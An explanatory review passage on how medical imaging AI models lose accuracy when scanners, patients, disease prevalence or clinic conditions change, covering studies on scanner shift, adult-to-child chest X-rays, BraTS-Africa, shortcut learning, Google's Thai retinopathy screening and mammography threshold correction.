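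Tissue slides vary before they reach a scanner. The usual stain combines haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue-purple, with eosin, which colours most of the rest pink. The strength of both colours depends on the recipe, the time in each bath and the age of the slide. Thicker tissue also looks darker, because the amount of light that passes through stain falls exponentially with the distance it travels.

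Slide scanners also change the image because they differ in lamp, colour filters, focus, pixel size and image compression. Scanning the same slides on several machines, as in the sarcoma study that compared Hamamatsu, 3D-Histech and Aperio scanners, isolates the effect of these differences. It can't show how well a model would work on slides stained by another laboratory.

### Training on one manufacturer and testing on another

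Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, compared how much a change of scanner manufacturer reduces model performance in MRI, CT and X-ray. They split each of seven public datasets into two groups by manufacturer, then assigned two thirds of each group's patients to training, a sixth to validation and a sixth to testing. They rescaled every image to a standard mean and spread, trained one network on each group, and tested each network on both groups' test sets. They repeated the whole procedure ten times with different random seeds.

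The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the AUC over the ten runs. "Other" means all manufacturers in the same dataset except the one named. The chest X-ray dataset identifies its manufacturers only by number.

| Scan and task | Trained on | Tested on same group | Tested on different group | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT, kidney tumour | Other (not Siemens) | 0.819 ± 0.059 | 0.763 ± 0.062 | −0.056 |
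| CT, malignant lung nodule | GE | 0.932 ± 0.038 | 0.900 ± 0.071 | −0.032 |
| CT, malignant lung nodule | Other | 0.943 ± 0.022 | 0.895 ± 0.060 | −0.048 |
| CT, head and neck tumour | GE | 0.942 ± 0.010 | 0.924 ± 0.056 | −0.018 |
| CT, head and neck tumour | Other | 0.943 ± 0.009 | 0.928 ± 0.056 | −0.015 |
| CT, virus status of throat cancer | GE | 0.749 ± 0.052 | 0.751 ± 0.053 | +0.002 |
| CT, virus status of throat cancer | Toshiba | 0.725 ± 0.128 | 0.738 ± 0.121 | +0.013 |
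| MRI, prostate tumour | Siemens | 0.791 ± 0.033 | 0.505 ± 0.074 | −0.286 |
| MRI, prostate tumour | Other | 0.692 ± 0.061 | 0.657 ± 0.089 | −0.035 |
| MRI, breast cancer stage | GE | 0.836 ± 0.085 | 0.764 ± 0.138 | −0.072 |
| MRI, breast cancer stage | Siemens | 0.791 ± 0.138 | 0.796 ± 0.086 | +0.005 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 3 | 0.898 ± 0.042 | 0.880 ± 0.030 | −0.018 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 5 | 0.917 ± 0.071 | 0.801 ± 0.071 | −0.116 |

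The mean change was −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-ray and −0.02 for CT. Guo and colleagues suggest that CT lost least because its settings are more standardised. This is physically plausible, but the ranking is based on few results. A single prostate network, which fell from 0.791 to chance level, accounts for most of the MRI loss. Without it, the MRI mean is −0.034, close to the CT figure. Only two of the 13 changes, the largest prostate and chest losses, are larger than both standard deviations in their row.

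The prostate result was also less one-sided than it looks. The network trained on other manufacturers' scans lost only 0.035 when it moved to Siemens scans, but the Siemens test scans seem to have been easier. On those scans it scored 0.657, against 0.791 for the network trained on Siemens scans. On the other manufacturers' scans, the Siemens network scored 0.505, against 0.692 for the network trained on them. Training on the wrong group therefore lowered scores substantially in both cases, by 0.134 on Siemens scans and 0.187 on the others. An appendix to the paper describes the opposite asymmetry, with the Siemens network generalising well, which is another reason not to rely on the asymmetry.

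Those groups also differed in more than manufacturer. *Deep learning-based automatic field of view planning for prostate MRI* used 1,474 scans from the same public collection and lists the machines. Siemens scanners produced 1,205 of the scans, nearly all at 3 tesla. Philips scanners produced the other 269, at least 217 of them at 1.5 tesla. Changing the manufacturer therefore usually meant changing the field strength, and perhaps the hospital, since three Dutch centres supplied the scans. The Philips test set would also have contained only about 45 scans.

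The chest X-rays all came from a single Brazilian hospital, so the loss of 0.116 can't be due to a change of hospital. The patients may still have differed between machines if, for example, one machine served the emergency department.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether adding Gaussian noise to the training images would make networks less sensitive to the scanner. They tried ten noise strengths on the prostate MRI, lung CT and kidney CT images. The noise never improved accuracy on images from the unfamiliar manufacturer, and it reduced accuracy on images from the familiar one. However, the noise may have been too strong. If they added it after rescaling the images, even the weakest level was as large as the whole spread of brightness in a typical image. Noise also can't reproduce the effect of a change in TR or TE, which alters the contrast between tissues.

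The study used networks that were already old in 2024, such as the 2017 DenseNet-121 for X-rays, and did not test large pretrained models. AuntMinnieEurope's *Making data speak the same language* reports that one such model, trained on 20,000 abdominal CT scans with their reports, kept its performance at a hospital that used only scanners from Canon, a manufacturer absent from its training data. That is encouraging, but the older networks also lost the least performance on CT.

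### Manufacturer or hospital?

Many hospitals buy most of their scanners from one company, which makes the effects of the scanner hard to separate from other differences between hospitals. *Comparison of intensity normalization methods in prostate, brain, and breast cancer* includes data from one site with 530 brain tumour patients, all scanned on Siemens machines, and another with 374, all scanned on GE machines. Comparing those two sites alone could not show whether a difference between them came from the manufacturer, the protocol or the patients.

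In *Impact of Imaging Acquisition and Protocol Variability on Artificial Intelligence Model Performance*, Zhu, Ozkara and colleagues (2026) analysed models that four teams had entered in a 2019 competition, using 1,177 head CT scans from five institutions. Scanner manufacturer was significantly associated with accuracy in detecting bleeding and acute stroke, but not in detecting mass effect (brain tissue pushed out of place) or judging whether a brain looked normal for its age. Institution and manufacturer overlapped so closely that the researchers had to leave institution out of the analysis. The apparent effect of manufacturer may therefore be partly due to differences between institutions.

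Thinner slices were associated with higher accuracy for bleeding and mass effect, but made no significant difference for stroke or normality for age. This is consistent with the averaging within a slice, which can hide a small bleed. An early stroke is usually faint but covers a larger area, so averaging should affect it less. Scan mode had no significant effect on any task.

The choice of model mattered most throughout. The competition's models were weak, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.59 on one task, so the findings may not apply to better models.

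### Scanning the same fruit with different settings

Researchers can remove the patient from the comparison by scanning an object that doesn't change. Khan, Bernatz and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning based Analysis for Radiomics Features Robustness in Real-World Deployment Scenarios*, used MRI scans of 16 fruits and vegetables, four each of kiwis, limes, apples and onions. The scans covered five MRI sequences, which are patterns of pulses and timings. Software computed 107 numbers describing the shape, brightness and texture of each outlined item, an approach called radiomics. A classifier then had to identify the item.

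Eight of the 107 features, mostly measures of shape and simple brightness statistics, were stable across all five sequences. A classifier trained on one sequence with those eight features had an F1 score of about 0.86 on other sequences. With all 107 features it scored 0.29, hardly better than guessing among four kinds of fruit. The other 99 features depended on the sequence as much as on the fruit, and a classifier trained on only one sequence could not separate the two effects.

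These scores are probably too high, because the same 16 objects appeared in both training and test scans. The published version, *Robustness of radiomics-based machine learning to real-world MRI distribution shifts* (2026), kept some of the fruits out of training altogether. It also found that the eight stable features held up best when the sequence changed, but reversed the preprint's conclusion about confidence. Khan and colleagues had put the calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, at about 0.12 and called the classifier inherently reliable. In the published tests, the error reached 0.4 when both the sequence and the way of outlining the fruit changed, which could mean being 90% confident but right only half the time.

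The experiment is strong evidence that scanner settings alone can make a model fail. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in hospitals, which rarely switch between entire sequences. Shape also distinguishes a lime from an onion better than it distinguishes many benign lumps from malignant ones, so doctors may lose more useful information by discarding texture.

Smaller changes, such as different MRI settings, also matter. Orlandi (2023), in *Repeatability and reproducibility of MRI-radiomic features*, scanned vegetables while varying repetition time (TR), echo time (TE), slice thickness and pixel size. Changing the volume that each pixel represents destabilized radiomic features the most. Preprocessing the images made features more stable under every change except slice thickness.

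### Separating the scanner from the size of the lesion

A model may do worse on a new scanner simply because the lesions in the new scans are smaller. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) controlled for lesion size when testing methods that learn what healthy brains look like and mark whatever deviates. They trained the methods on nearly 3,000 T1-weighted scans from six scanners, then tested them on brain scans of stroke patients, 262 from scanners in the training data and 227 from other scanners. They sorted both test sets into four groups by total lesion volume and compared the Dice scores within each group.

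Most methods that redraw a scan as a healthy brain and then mark the differences did significantly worse on unfamiliar scanners when the lesions were large. Methods that instead use a pretrained network to extract a scan's features and compare them with those of healthy brains were largely unaffected, with one exception. The two most accurate methods, Disyre and ANDi, were among those that lost accuracy, so robustness alone would be a poor reason to choose a method.

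For small lesions, the gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar scanners narrowed, and lesion size had a stronger effect than the scanner. The gap narrowed because the methods found few small lesions on any scanner, so accuracy was already low on familiar scanners and could not fall much further.

Matching the lesions also did not control for differences between hospitals, since an unfamiliar scanner is usually in an unfamiliar hospital. The same problem affects the study's test on healthy brains, in which the methods generally produced the most false alarms on 1.5-tesla scans. Frotscher and colleagues attribute this to poorer image quality and to the small number of 1.5-tesla scans in training. But those scans came from Munich, Oulu and Orangeburg, while the 3-tesla scans in the same collection came from Atlanta, Palo Alto and Ann Arbor, so the people scanned also differed.

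## When is it the patient, not the machine, that differs?

Scans of two people from the same scanner can differ more than scans of one person from two scanners. A model trained mostly on adults with intact organs may therefore fail on a child, or on someone who has lost a kidney, even if the hospital uses the same scanner and settings that produced the training data.

### How anatomy can mislead a model

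Age can reverse the contrast between white and grey matter on a brain scan. In adults, white matter looks brighter on a T1-weighted scan because myelin, the fatty sheath around nerve fibres, shortens T1. Most of a newborn's white matter still lacks myelin, so it looks darker than grey matter, and for a while in the first year the two look almost the same. A segmentation network trained on adults may confuse the two tissues. In a baby's chest X-ray, the thymus, a gland that shrinks after childhood, can cast a shadow beside the heart that a model trained on adults may mistake for a mass.

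Body size affects both the noise in a CT scan and how clearly the organs' edges show. In a large body, the fat between the organs makes their edges clear because it appears much darker than they do. In a child or a very thin adult, the liver, a kidney and the bowel may touch, and the model's outline of one organ can spill into the next.

A patient's sex affects chest X-rays because breast tissue casts a faint shadow over the lower lungs. A model trained mostly on X-rays of men may mistake this shadow for pneumonia or fluid. If a surgeon has removed one breast, the lung on that side looks darker, and the model may flag the other lung even though it is normal.

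Some people are born with their organs in mirror image. A network that relies on position may label their spleen as the liver. In a horseshoe kidney, the two kidneys join at their lower ends, and a model trained on separate kidneys may leave out the tissue that connects them.

Surgery changes anatomy in ways the training data don't include, by removing organs or leaving cavities. After a kidney is removed, bowel often moves into the gap, and a model trained only on patients with two kidneys may label the bowel as the second kidney. A network trained on brain scans from before surgery may mistake the fluid-filled cavity left by the operation for tumour.

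Metal implants cause bright and dark streaks in CT and distort MRI, so an artificial hip can obscure part of the bladder that a model is meant to segment. Implants can also act as shortcuts. Pacemakers are more common in people with heart disease, so a classifier meant to detect enlarged hearts may learn to recognise pacemakers instead.

The same disease can look different at different stages. Early diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, may show only as a few tiny red dots, while the advanced disease can cause large haemorrhages. A model trained mainly on advanced cases may classify early cases as healthy.

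### Chest X-ray models moved from adults to children

In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) measured how a patient's age affects recent models by training eight networks on adult chest X-rays and testing them on children's. Six were foundation models, already trained on large image collections, and two were older convolutional networks. The adult X-rays came from VinDr-CXR, which has 18,000 images. The children's came from PediCXR, which has 9,125, including a test set of 1,397. The researchers reduced both datasets to five shared labels: no finding, pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumour and other diseases.

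They adapted each network in three ways: training only a new classifier on top of it, training that classifier and the network's last block of layers, or training the whole network. All of this training used adult images. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the five labels and three runs.

| Network | Main pretraining images | Adults, classifier only | Children, classifier only | Children, last block too | Children, whole network |
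|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| MedCLIP | Medical images and text | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical images and text | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| DINOv2 | Ordinary images | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| BioViL-T | Chest X-rays and reports | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| DenseNet-121 | Ordinary images | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
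| EfficientNet-B0 | Ordinary images | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | Ordinary images and text | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

Every network scored at least 0.10 lower on children than on adults. Training more layers raised the average score on children from 0.61 to 0.66 and then 0.69, but nearly all of that gain came from networks that had started out poor. The best score on children was 0.79 with only a new classifier and 0.80 with any amount of fine-tuning. More training on adults lowered the scores of MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP on children.

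Pretraining on medical images often helped, but not always. BioViL-T was pretrained on chest X-rays and their reports, yet with a new classifier it scored 0.39 on children, which is worse than chance. On average, it ranked children with a given label below those without it.

Age is probably not the only cause of these losses. Inácio and colleagues point out that the adult and child images come from different datasets, so differences in equipment may contribute. The labelling also differs. Three radiologists read each adult training image, and a disease counted as present if any of them reported it, while one radiologist read each child's image. If each radiologist independently marks a doubtful shadow as pneumonia 30% of the time, the adult label will be positive in 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of such cases, compared with 30% for the child's label.

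Some findings, such as lung tumour, were also rare in the children, so a few cases could move the average as much as many cases of pneumonia.

Other work supports a loss of roughly this size for a single disease. Inácio and colleagues cite a study in which a pneumonia network's AUC fell from 0.95 in adults to 0.82 in children. In another study they cite, a network's score on children rose from 0.893 to 0.963 after additional training on unlabelled X-rays of children. Recovering some of the lost performance may therefore require images of children rather than more training on adults.

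### How well do brain tumour models work on African scans?

Networks that outline gliomas, the most common tumours that start in the brain, are mostly trained on data from the Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge, a competition held since 2012. Most of its scans come from high-income countries. In 2023 the organisers added BraTS-Africa, with scans of 60 patients from sub-Saharan Africa.

The systematic review *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning* (Almudaimeegh, Alwashmi and Hamd, 2026) reports that models trained mainly on North American and European scans lose 3–5% of their Dice score on BraTS-Africa. The figure has no clear primary source. The only paper about BraTS-Africa in the review's reference list is *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge 2023* (Adewole, Rudie and colleagues, 2023), which announces the competition, describes the data and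 scoring, and calls it "unclear" whether existing methods would work in the region. It appeared in May 2023, before the competition ended, so it is unlikely to have measured the loss.

The review may have compared the best scores on different datasets. Its tables list best whole-tumour Dice scores of 0.87 on BraTS-Africa and 0.93 on BraTS 2021, a difference of about 6 points. But those scores come from different networks, so they don't show how much any one network's score drops between the datasets.

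A direct comparison has to test the same network on both groups, and the African group has been very small. *Bridging the Gap* (2023) submitted a network trained on the main BraTS data to both the main competition and the African one, whose validation sets had 219 and 15 patients. Leaving out one outlier among the 15 raised the Dice score of a version fine-tuned on African scans by 3.4 points for the tumour core and 4.1 for the part that takes up contrast dye. A single patient could therefore account for a loss of 3–5%.

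The scoring rule can matter even more. *Resource-Efficient Glioma Segmentation on Sub-Saharan MRI* (Sidume, 2025) lists results on BraTS-Africa under two rules. The network nnU-Net scored 0.91 for the whole tumour under the older rule, which compares all the tumour tissue at once, and 0.85 under the newer one, which scores each lesion separately. Comparing a score under the older rule on one dataset with a score under the newer rule on the other would show a large drop even if the network worked equally well on both.

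Scanner quality is one plausible cause of any real loss. Adewole and colleagues note that scans from the region often have poor contrast and resolution, but also that patients tend to arrive at a later stage of disease. They suspect higher rates of gliomatosis cerebri too, in which tumour cells spread widely through the brain without forming a single mass. A better scanner would not remove these differences in disease.

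Networks still seem able to segment the whole tumour accurately on the poorer scans. Under the older rule, an ensemble of MedNeXt networks scored 0.92 on BraTS-Africa, close to the 0.93 that the review by Almudaimeegh and colleagues gives MedNeXt on the main 2023 data. The ensemble had presumably trained on some African scans. Even a network trained on only the 60 African cases reached 0.84 in *Optimizing the nnU-Net model for brain tumor (Glioma) segmentation* (2025).

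*Generative Style Transfer for MRI Image Segmentation* (2025) created extra training images by combining African scans with the style of high-quality BraTS scans. This did little to help, with no significant difference among the paper's three models. The result is weak evidence against scanner quality as the main cause, because the dataset was small and changing the style can't restore detail that the scanner never recorded.

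Two features of the data may hide part of the loss. Networks trained on earlier BraTS data drew the first outlines for the labels, and radiologists then corrected them. If the radiologists missed small errors, a similar network would score higher by repeating them. Later-stage tumours may also be larger, and the same boundary error lowers Dice less on a larger tumour. If a network draws the edge of a round tumour 1 mm inside the true edge, its Dice score is 0.84 for a tumour with a radius of 10 mm and 0.95 for one with a radius of 30 mm.

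None of these studies shows how much of the loss comes from scanners. The published files make this hard to find out, because the standard BraTS processing resamples every scan to the same resolution and removes the metadata. One could blur the main BraTS scans and add noise until they match the African ones in quality. The loss on these degraded scans would estimate the scanner's share, and any further loss on the African scans would point to differences in patients or labels. In January 2026, *Training Beyond Convergence* still called it "uncertain" whether models trained on BraTS data would work in the region's clinics.

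### When the disease becomes rarer

Prevalence shift can make a model less useful even when neither the anatomy nor the images change. The classifier described earlier flags 90% of ill people (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). The table shows its results for 1,000 people.

| Prevalence | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Share of positive results that are right |
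|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 8% |

Doctors call this share the positive predictive value. It falls with prevalence even though sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same.

A network's probabilities also depend on the disease prevalence in its training data. They are easy to correct if the prevalence in the new population is known. Suppose a network trained at 10% prevalence is used in a population with 1% prevalence, and it gives a patient a 50% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 1. The odds of disease before the scan were 1 to 9 in training but are 1 to 99 in the new population, 11 times lower. Dividing the network's odds by 11 gives corrected odds of 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%.

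Screening also tends to find earlier and subtler cases, which this correction does not account for. If sensitivity falls to 60% at a prevalence of 1%, only 6 of the 105 positive results will be right.

Disease prevalence may also explain some of the results in children. With only a new classifier, MedCLIP's AUC fell from 0.92 in adults to 0.79 in children, but its F1 score fell further, from 0.59 to 0.26. F1 depends on how common each disease is and on the decision threshold, which Inácio and colleagues kept at 0.5 for both groups.

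### A pneumonia network that could recognise the hospital

Differences in prevalence become more dangerous when a network can identify which hospital an image came from. The best-known example is a 2018 study by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

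A network trained to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. It partly used the small metal markers that staff place in the corner of an X-ray to show left and right.

A model could score well at detecting pneumonia just by recognising which hospital an image came from. In the combined data from NIH and Mount Sinai, about 92% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, while about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore gives an AUC of 0.86.

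The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. To test whether the difference in prevalence caused this gap, the researchers resampled the data. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network scored higher on test images from those hospitals than when the rates were equal, but its score at Indiana did not improve significantly. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital an image came from as a shortcut.

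The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 is not a reliable measure of how much worse the network read lungs in Indiana. The 0.931 was inflated because the network could get much of that score by telling the two hospitals apart. Indiana had fewer than 40 pneumonia images, so the 0.815 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885. Performance at an outside hospital was significantly lower in only three of the study's five comparisons.

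*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley et al., 2019) reported an AUC of 0.78 for a network trained to detect hip fractures in X-rays. The AUC fell to 0.52, close to chance, on a test set matched for patient characteristics, such as age, and hospital variables, such as the scanner. The network had apparently relied on patient and hospital differences associated with fractures and learned very little about the fractures themselves.

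Classifiers can also use shortcuts within a single hospital. In *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues examined a classifier for collapsed lungs. Its AUC was 0.94 when the positive images showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors use to treat the condition, and 0.77 when they did not. The classifier was less reliable for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

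Matching or resampling the test data, as in the pneumonia and hip studies, gives better evidence of a shortcut than showing that a network can recognise the hospital or the scanner.

### A retinal model that missed every case of diabetic retinopathy

*A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* (Abinash and Krishnamoorthy, 2026) includes a test in which disease stage and image colour changed together. Its network sorts retinal photographs into cataract, diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and normal. On held-out images from its own dataset, the network found all 165 cases of diabetic retinopathy, with no false alarms for the disease.

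The external test had 3,907 images, 457 of which showed moderate or worse diabetic retinopathy. In the first run, the network detected none of the 457. The highest probability of retinopathy it assigned to any of them was 0.17, lower than the 0.25 from a uniform guess among four classes.

Abinash and Krishnamoorthy suggest two causes. The training images mostly showed advanced retinopathy with obvious lesions, while the external set included many moderate cases. The external images also had a different colour cast. The researchers therefore applied a colour-constancy correction, which removes an overall tint, and averaged the network's predictions over six altered versions of each image. With both steps, the network found 181 of the 457 cases, or 39.6%.

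The colour correction probably contributed little to the improvement. With six-version averaging but without the correction, overall accuracy was already 87.25%. Adding the correction raised it to 87.41%, a net gain of about six images. The averaging evidently helped much more, which is odd because it barely changed the results on the network's own dataset. The first failure may therefore have had another cause that the paper does not identify. The researchers also chose the correction after seeing the failure, and they treat the uncorrected result as their main estimate.

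The remaining errors are partly due to thresholds. After both steps, the AUC for retinopathy was 0.988, so the network usually ranked images with the disease above the others. But it still gave most of the diseased images a higher probability for some other class. A different decision rule might have detected many more of them, but choosing one would require labelled images from the new source.

The perfect score on the original dataset may be a sign of a shortcut. That dataset combines photographs from several collections. If most of its retinopathy images came from one of them, the network could have learned to recognise the camera, much as the pneumonia network could recognise the hospital. The public files do not list each image's source or patient, so the researchers could not keep images from the same source or patient together when they divided the data.

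### Which differences should a model ignore?

A model should ignore a tint from the camera, but not the colour of a haemorrhage. Abinash and Krishnamoorthy's correction slightly lowered performance on the original dataset, which they attribute to the loss of colour information that helps separate the classes. Differences between scanners are generally worth removing, but a correction that also removes differences in anatomy may hide what a doctor needs to see.

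Images alone may not show which kind of difference is present. Suppose a measurement averages 100 in healthy people and 120 in ill people, and a model raises an alarm above 110. At hospital A, where one person in ten is ill, the overall average is 102. At hospital B it is 114. There are at least two possible reasons:

- The scanner at B adds 12 to every measurement. Healthy people there average 112 and set off false alarms until someone subtracts 12.
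- The scanners agree, but seven in ten people at B are ill. Subtracting 12 would lower the average for ill people to 108, and the model would miss most of them.

With groups this clearly separated, the two cases could be told apart from the full set of measurements, which would cluster around 112 and 132 in the first case and around 100 and 120 in the second. In real images the groups usually overlap, and age, disease and scanner may all change the same feature. A smaller measured brain volume, for example, could be due to older patients, more dementia or a scanner that blurs the brain's edge.

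Scanning the same people on both machines can separate the effect of the scanner from differences between patients, because the anatomy stays the same. Few hospitals have such scans, but most know their patients' ages, sexes and reasons for referral. If these differ greatly between two hospitals, the images should differ too, even after a perfect correction for the scanner.

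## What has happened when medical imaging models met working clinics?

In a clinic, image quality depends on the room, the operator and the time available, as well as the machine and the patient. One of the fullest accounts of a model used in these conditions is of a Google network that screens retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes at check-ups and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to 10 weeks to reply. Google's AI could in principle return a result in less than 10 minutes.

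The network had done well in earlier tests. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested it on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All were gradable, meaning clear enough to judge, so the test couldn't show how the network would perform on blurred or dark photographs.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the network (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). They visited regularly over eight months (Beede, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, 2020).

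Google's system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39%, presumably because clinics differed. Google had trained the network on high-quality images and, for safety, set the system to reject any image below a certain quality. But the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. A retinal camera takes its picture through the pupil, which narrows in a bright room, so parts of the image may come out dark.

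Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing images. Slow internet connections caused further delays because the system sent every image to a remote server. One nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in the first two hours of one day.

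Accepting poorer images would give more patients an immediate answer, but the network would then be grading images unlike those it was trained on. Google instead changed the study's procedure so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected image and the patient's records before deciding whether a visit was necessary. This saved some patients a journey but gave work back to the specialists, who were already scarce. Nurses could not easily take their place because, according to Beede and colleagues, most felt able to recognise signs of the disease but did not know how to judge its severity.

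The network's accuracy stayed high in the trial that ran alongside this fieldwork. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) covers 7,651 patients at nine clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The network found 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the Thai retinal specialists who checked its results. Specificity was about 95% for both. In total, 31.5% of patients received a referral for disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images.

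Yuan and Lee (2022) point out in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* that the trial did not show whether patients who get an immediate result are more likely to attend their referral, or whether the health service has enough specialists to treat everyone the network identifies.

*Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, March 2026) reports that the programme has since grown to more than one million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia, with a diagnosis in as little as two minutes. This is Google's own count, given without a rejection rate, so it isn't evidence that the problem with poor images has gone away.

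### How a new scanner can upset a fixed threshold

Nurses could see when the Thai system rejected an image. A change of mammography scanner is harder to notice, because a cancer classifier may still score every image. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, studied this problem using past screening images. They trained a network on British mammograms and set its decision threshold so that sensitivity and specificity were equal on 3,221 cases from Hologic scanners. They then tested the network with the same threshold on images from three other makes of scanner.

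The AUC held up on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed substantially. If a new scanner raises every score by 0.2, for example, the AUC stays the same, but many healthy women now score above the threshold. If it lowers every score by the same amount, the network misses more cancers.

The table gives Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, before and after a correction that Roschewitz and colleagues propose.

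| Scanner | Country | Cases | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 4,152 | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | UK | 3,904 | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE | UK | 4,115 | 0.644 | 0.640 |

On the IMS Giotto images, sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.295, so if one was close to 100%, the other was about 30%. After the correction, each would be about 83% if they were equal. These were also the only images from Hungary, so differences between the women there and those elsewhere may have contributed to the drop in performance.

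The index hardly changed on the Siemens and GE images, so the old threshold had mainly shifted the balance between missed cancers and false alarms.

### Aligning the new scores with the old ones

The correction, called unsupervised prediction alignment, requires no diagnoses:

1. Run the network on a reference set of images from the old scanner and on recent images from the new one.
2. For each score on the new scanner, calculate the share of new images that score lower. Then find the score that has the same share of reference images below it.
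3. Join these pairs of scores with straight lines to form a conversion curve, and convert every later score from the new scanner before applying the original threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and 80% of the reference images score below it. On the new scanner, 80% of images score below 0.7. The curve converts 0.7 to 0.5, so an image that scores 0.6 on the new scanner no longer sets off an alarm.

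Moving the threshold to 0.7 would have the same effect on the alarms, but it would leave the scores miscalibrated. Converting the scores also reduced their calibration error on images from an unfamiliar scanner from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 measured on the reference images.

About 250 cases, or 1,000 images, from the new scanner were enough to restore the balance between sensitivity and specificity. Results were stable and close to their best with 500 cases from the new scanner and 1,000 from the old one, and many screening sites see 500 women within days. Each scanner has its own curve, so a software update on one scanner does not affect the curves for the others.

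Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated such an update by sharpening the Hologic images partway through a series of 250 cases a week. The balance shifted suddenly, and the correction soon restored it. But they fitted the curve to the previous two weeks of images, so in the first week after an update it would still be based entirely on images from the old software.

A real software update may change more than an image's sharpness. *The impact of updated imaging software* examined an update to ultrasound software that measures how stiff a breast lump is. Some machine-learning models generalised well to the new version, others poorly.

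### When alignment makes things worse

The method assumes that cancer is about equally common in both sets of images. It always leaves the same share of images above the threshold, whatever changed the scores. With a sensitivity and specificity of 83%, and cancer in 2% of the images, that share is about 18%. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the hospital then uses the network in a clinic where 30% of images show cancer. The correction would still leave only 18% above the threshold. Even if all of those showed cancer, the network would miss nearly 40% of the cancers.

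If the new prevalence is known, resampling the reference set to match it solves this problem. If nobody knows why the scores have changed, Roschewitz and colleagues advise against correcting them automatically. They suggest waiting a few days so that a person can check whether the change comes from different patients rather than the scanner.

Alignment also can't help a network that no longer separates ill people from healthy ones, because the conversion doesn't change how the images are ranked. It wouldn't improve the prostate network whose AUC fell to 0.505 on scans from other manufacturers.

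### Trials in working hospitals

Roschewitz and colleagues simulated changes over time, but a similar problem has since appeared in live screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a Google mammography network that ran on 9,266 cases at 12 sites without influencing anyone's care. The images or their scores differed enough from earlier data that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold, even though they had already tested the network on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. In that retrospective test, the network detected 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader detected 43.7%.

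One solution is to set a separate threshold for each device, but collecting enough cancer cases to do this may take years because cancers are rare in screening. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) compared general and device-specific thresholds for a commercial algorithm on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three devices. The data included only 130 cancers, an average of about 43 per device. With 43 cancers, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

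A hospital can find such problems before they affect patients by running a model in the background without showing doctors its results. *The silent trial* describes a test like this, in which a model for obstructed kidneys did far worse on new patients than in development. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61, and more of them had an obstructed right kidney. Their images also looked different after the same preprocessing. When the researchers gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney, its AUC improved only slightly. This makes the change in the images a more likely cause, although adding two inputs may not fully correct for a different group of patients.

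### Chest X-rays of US veterans

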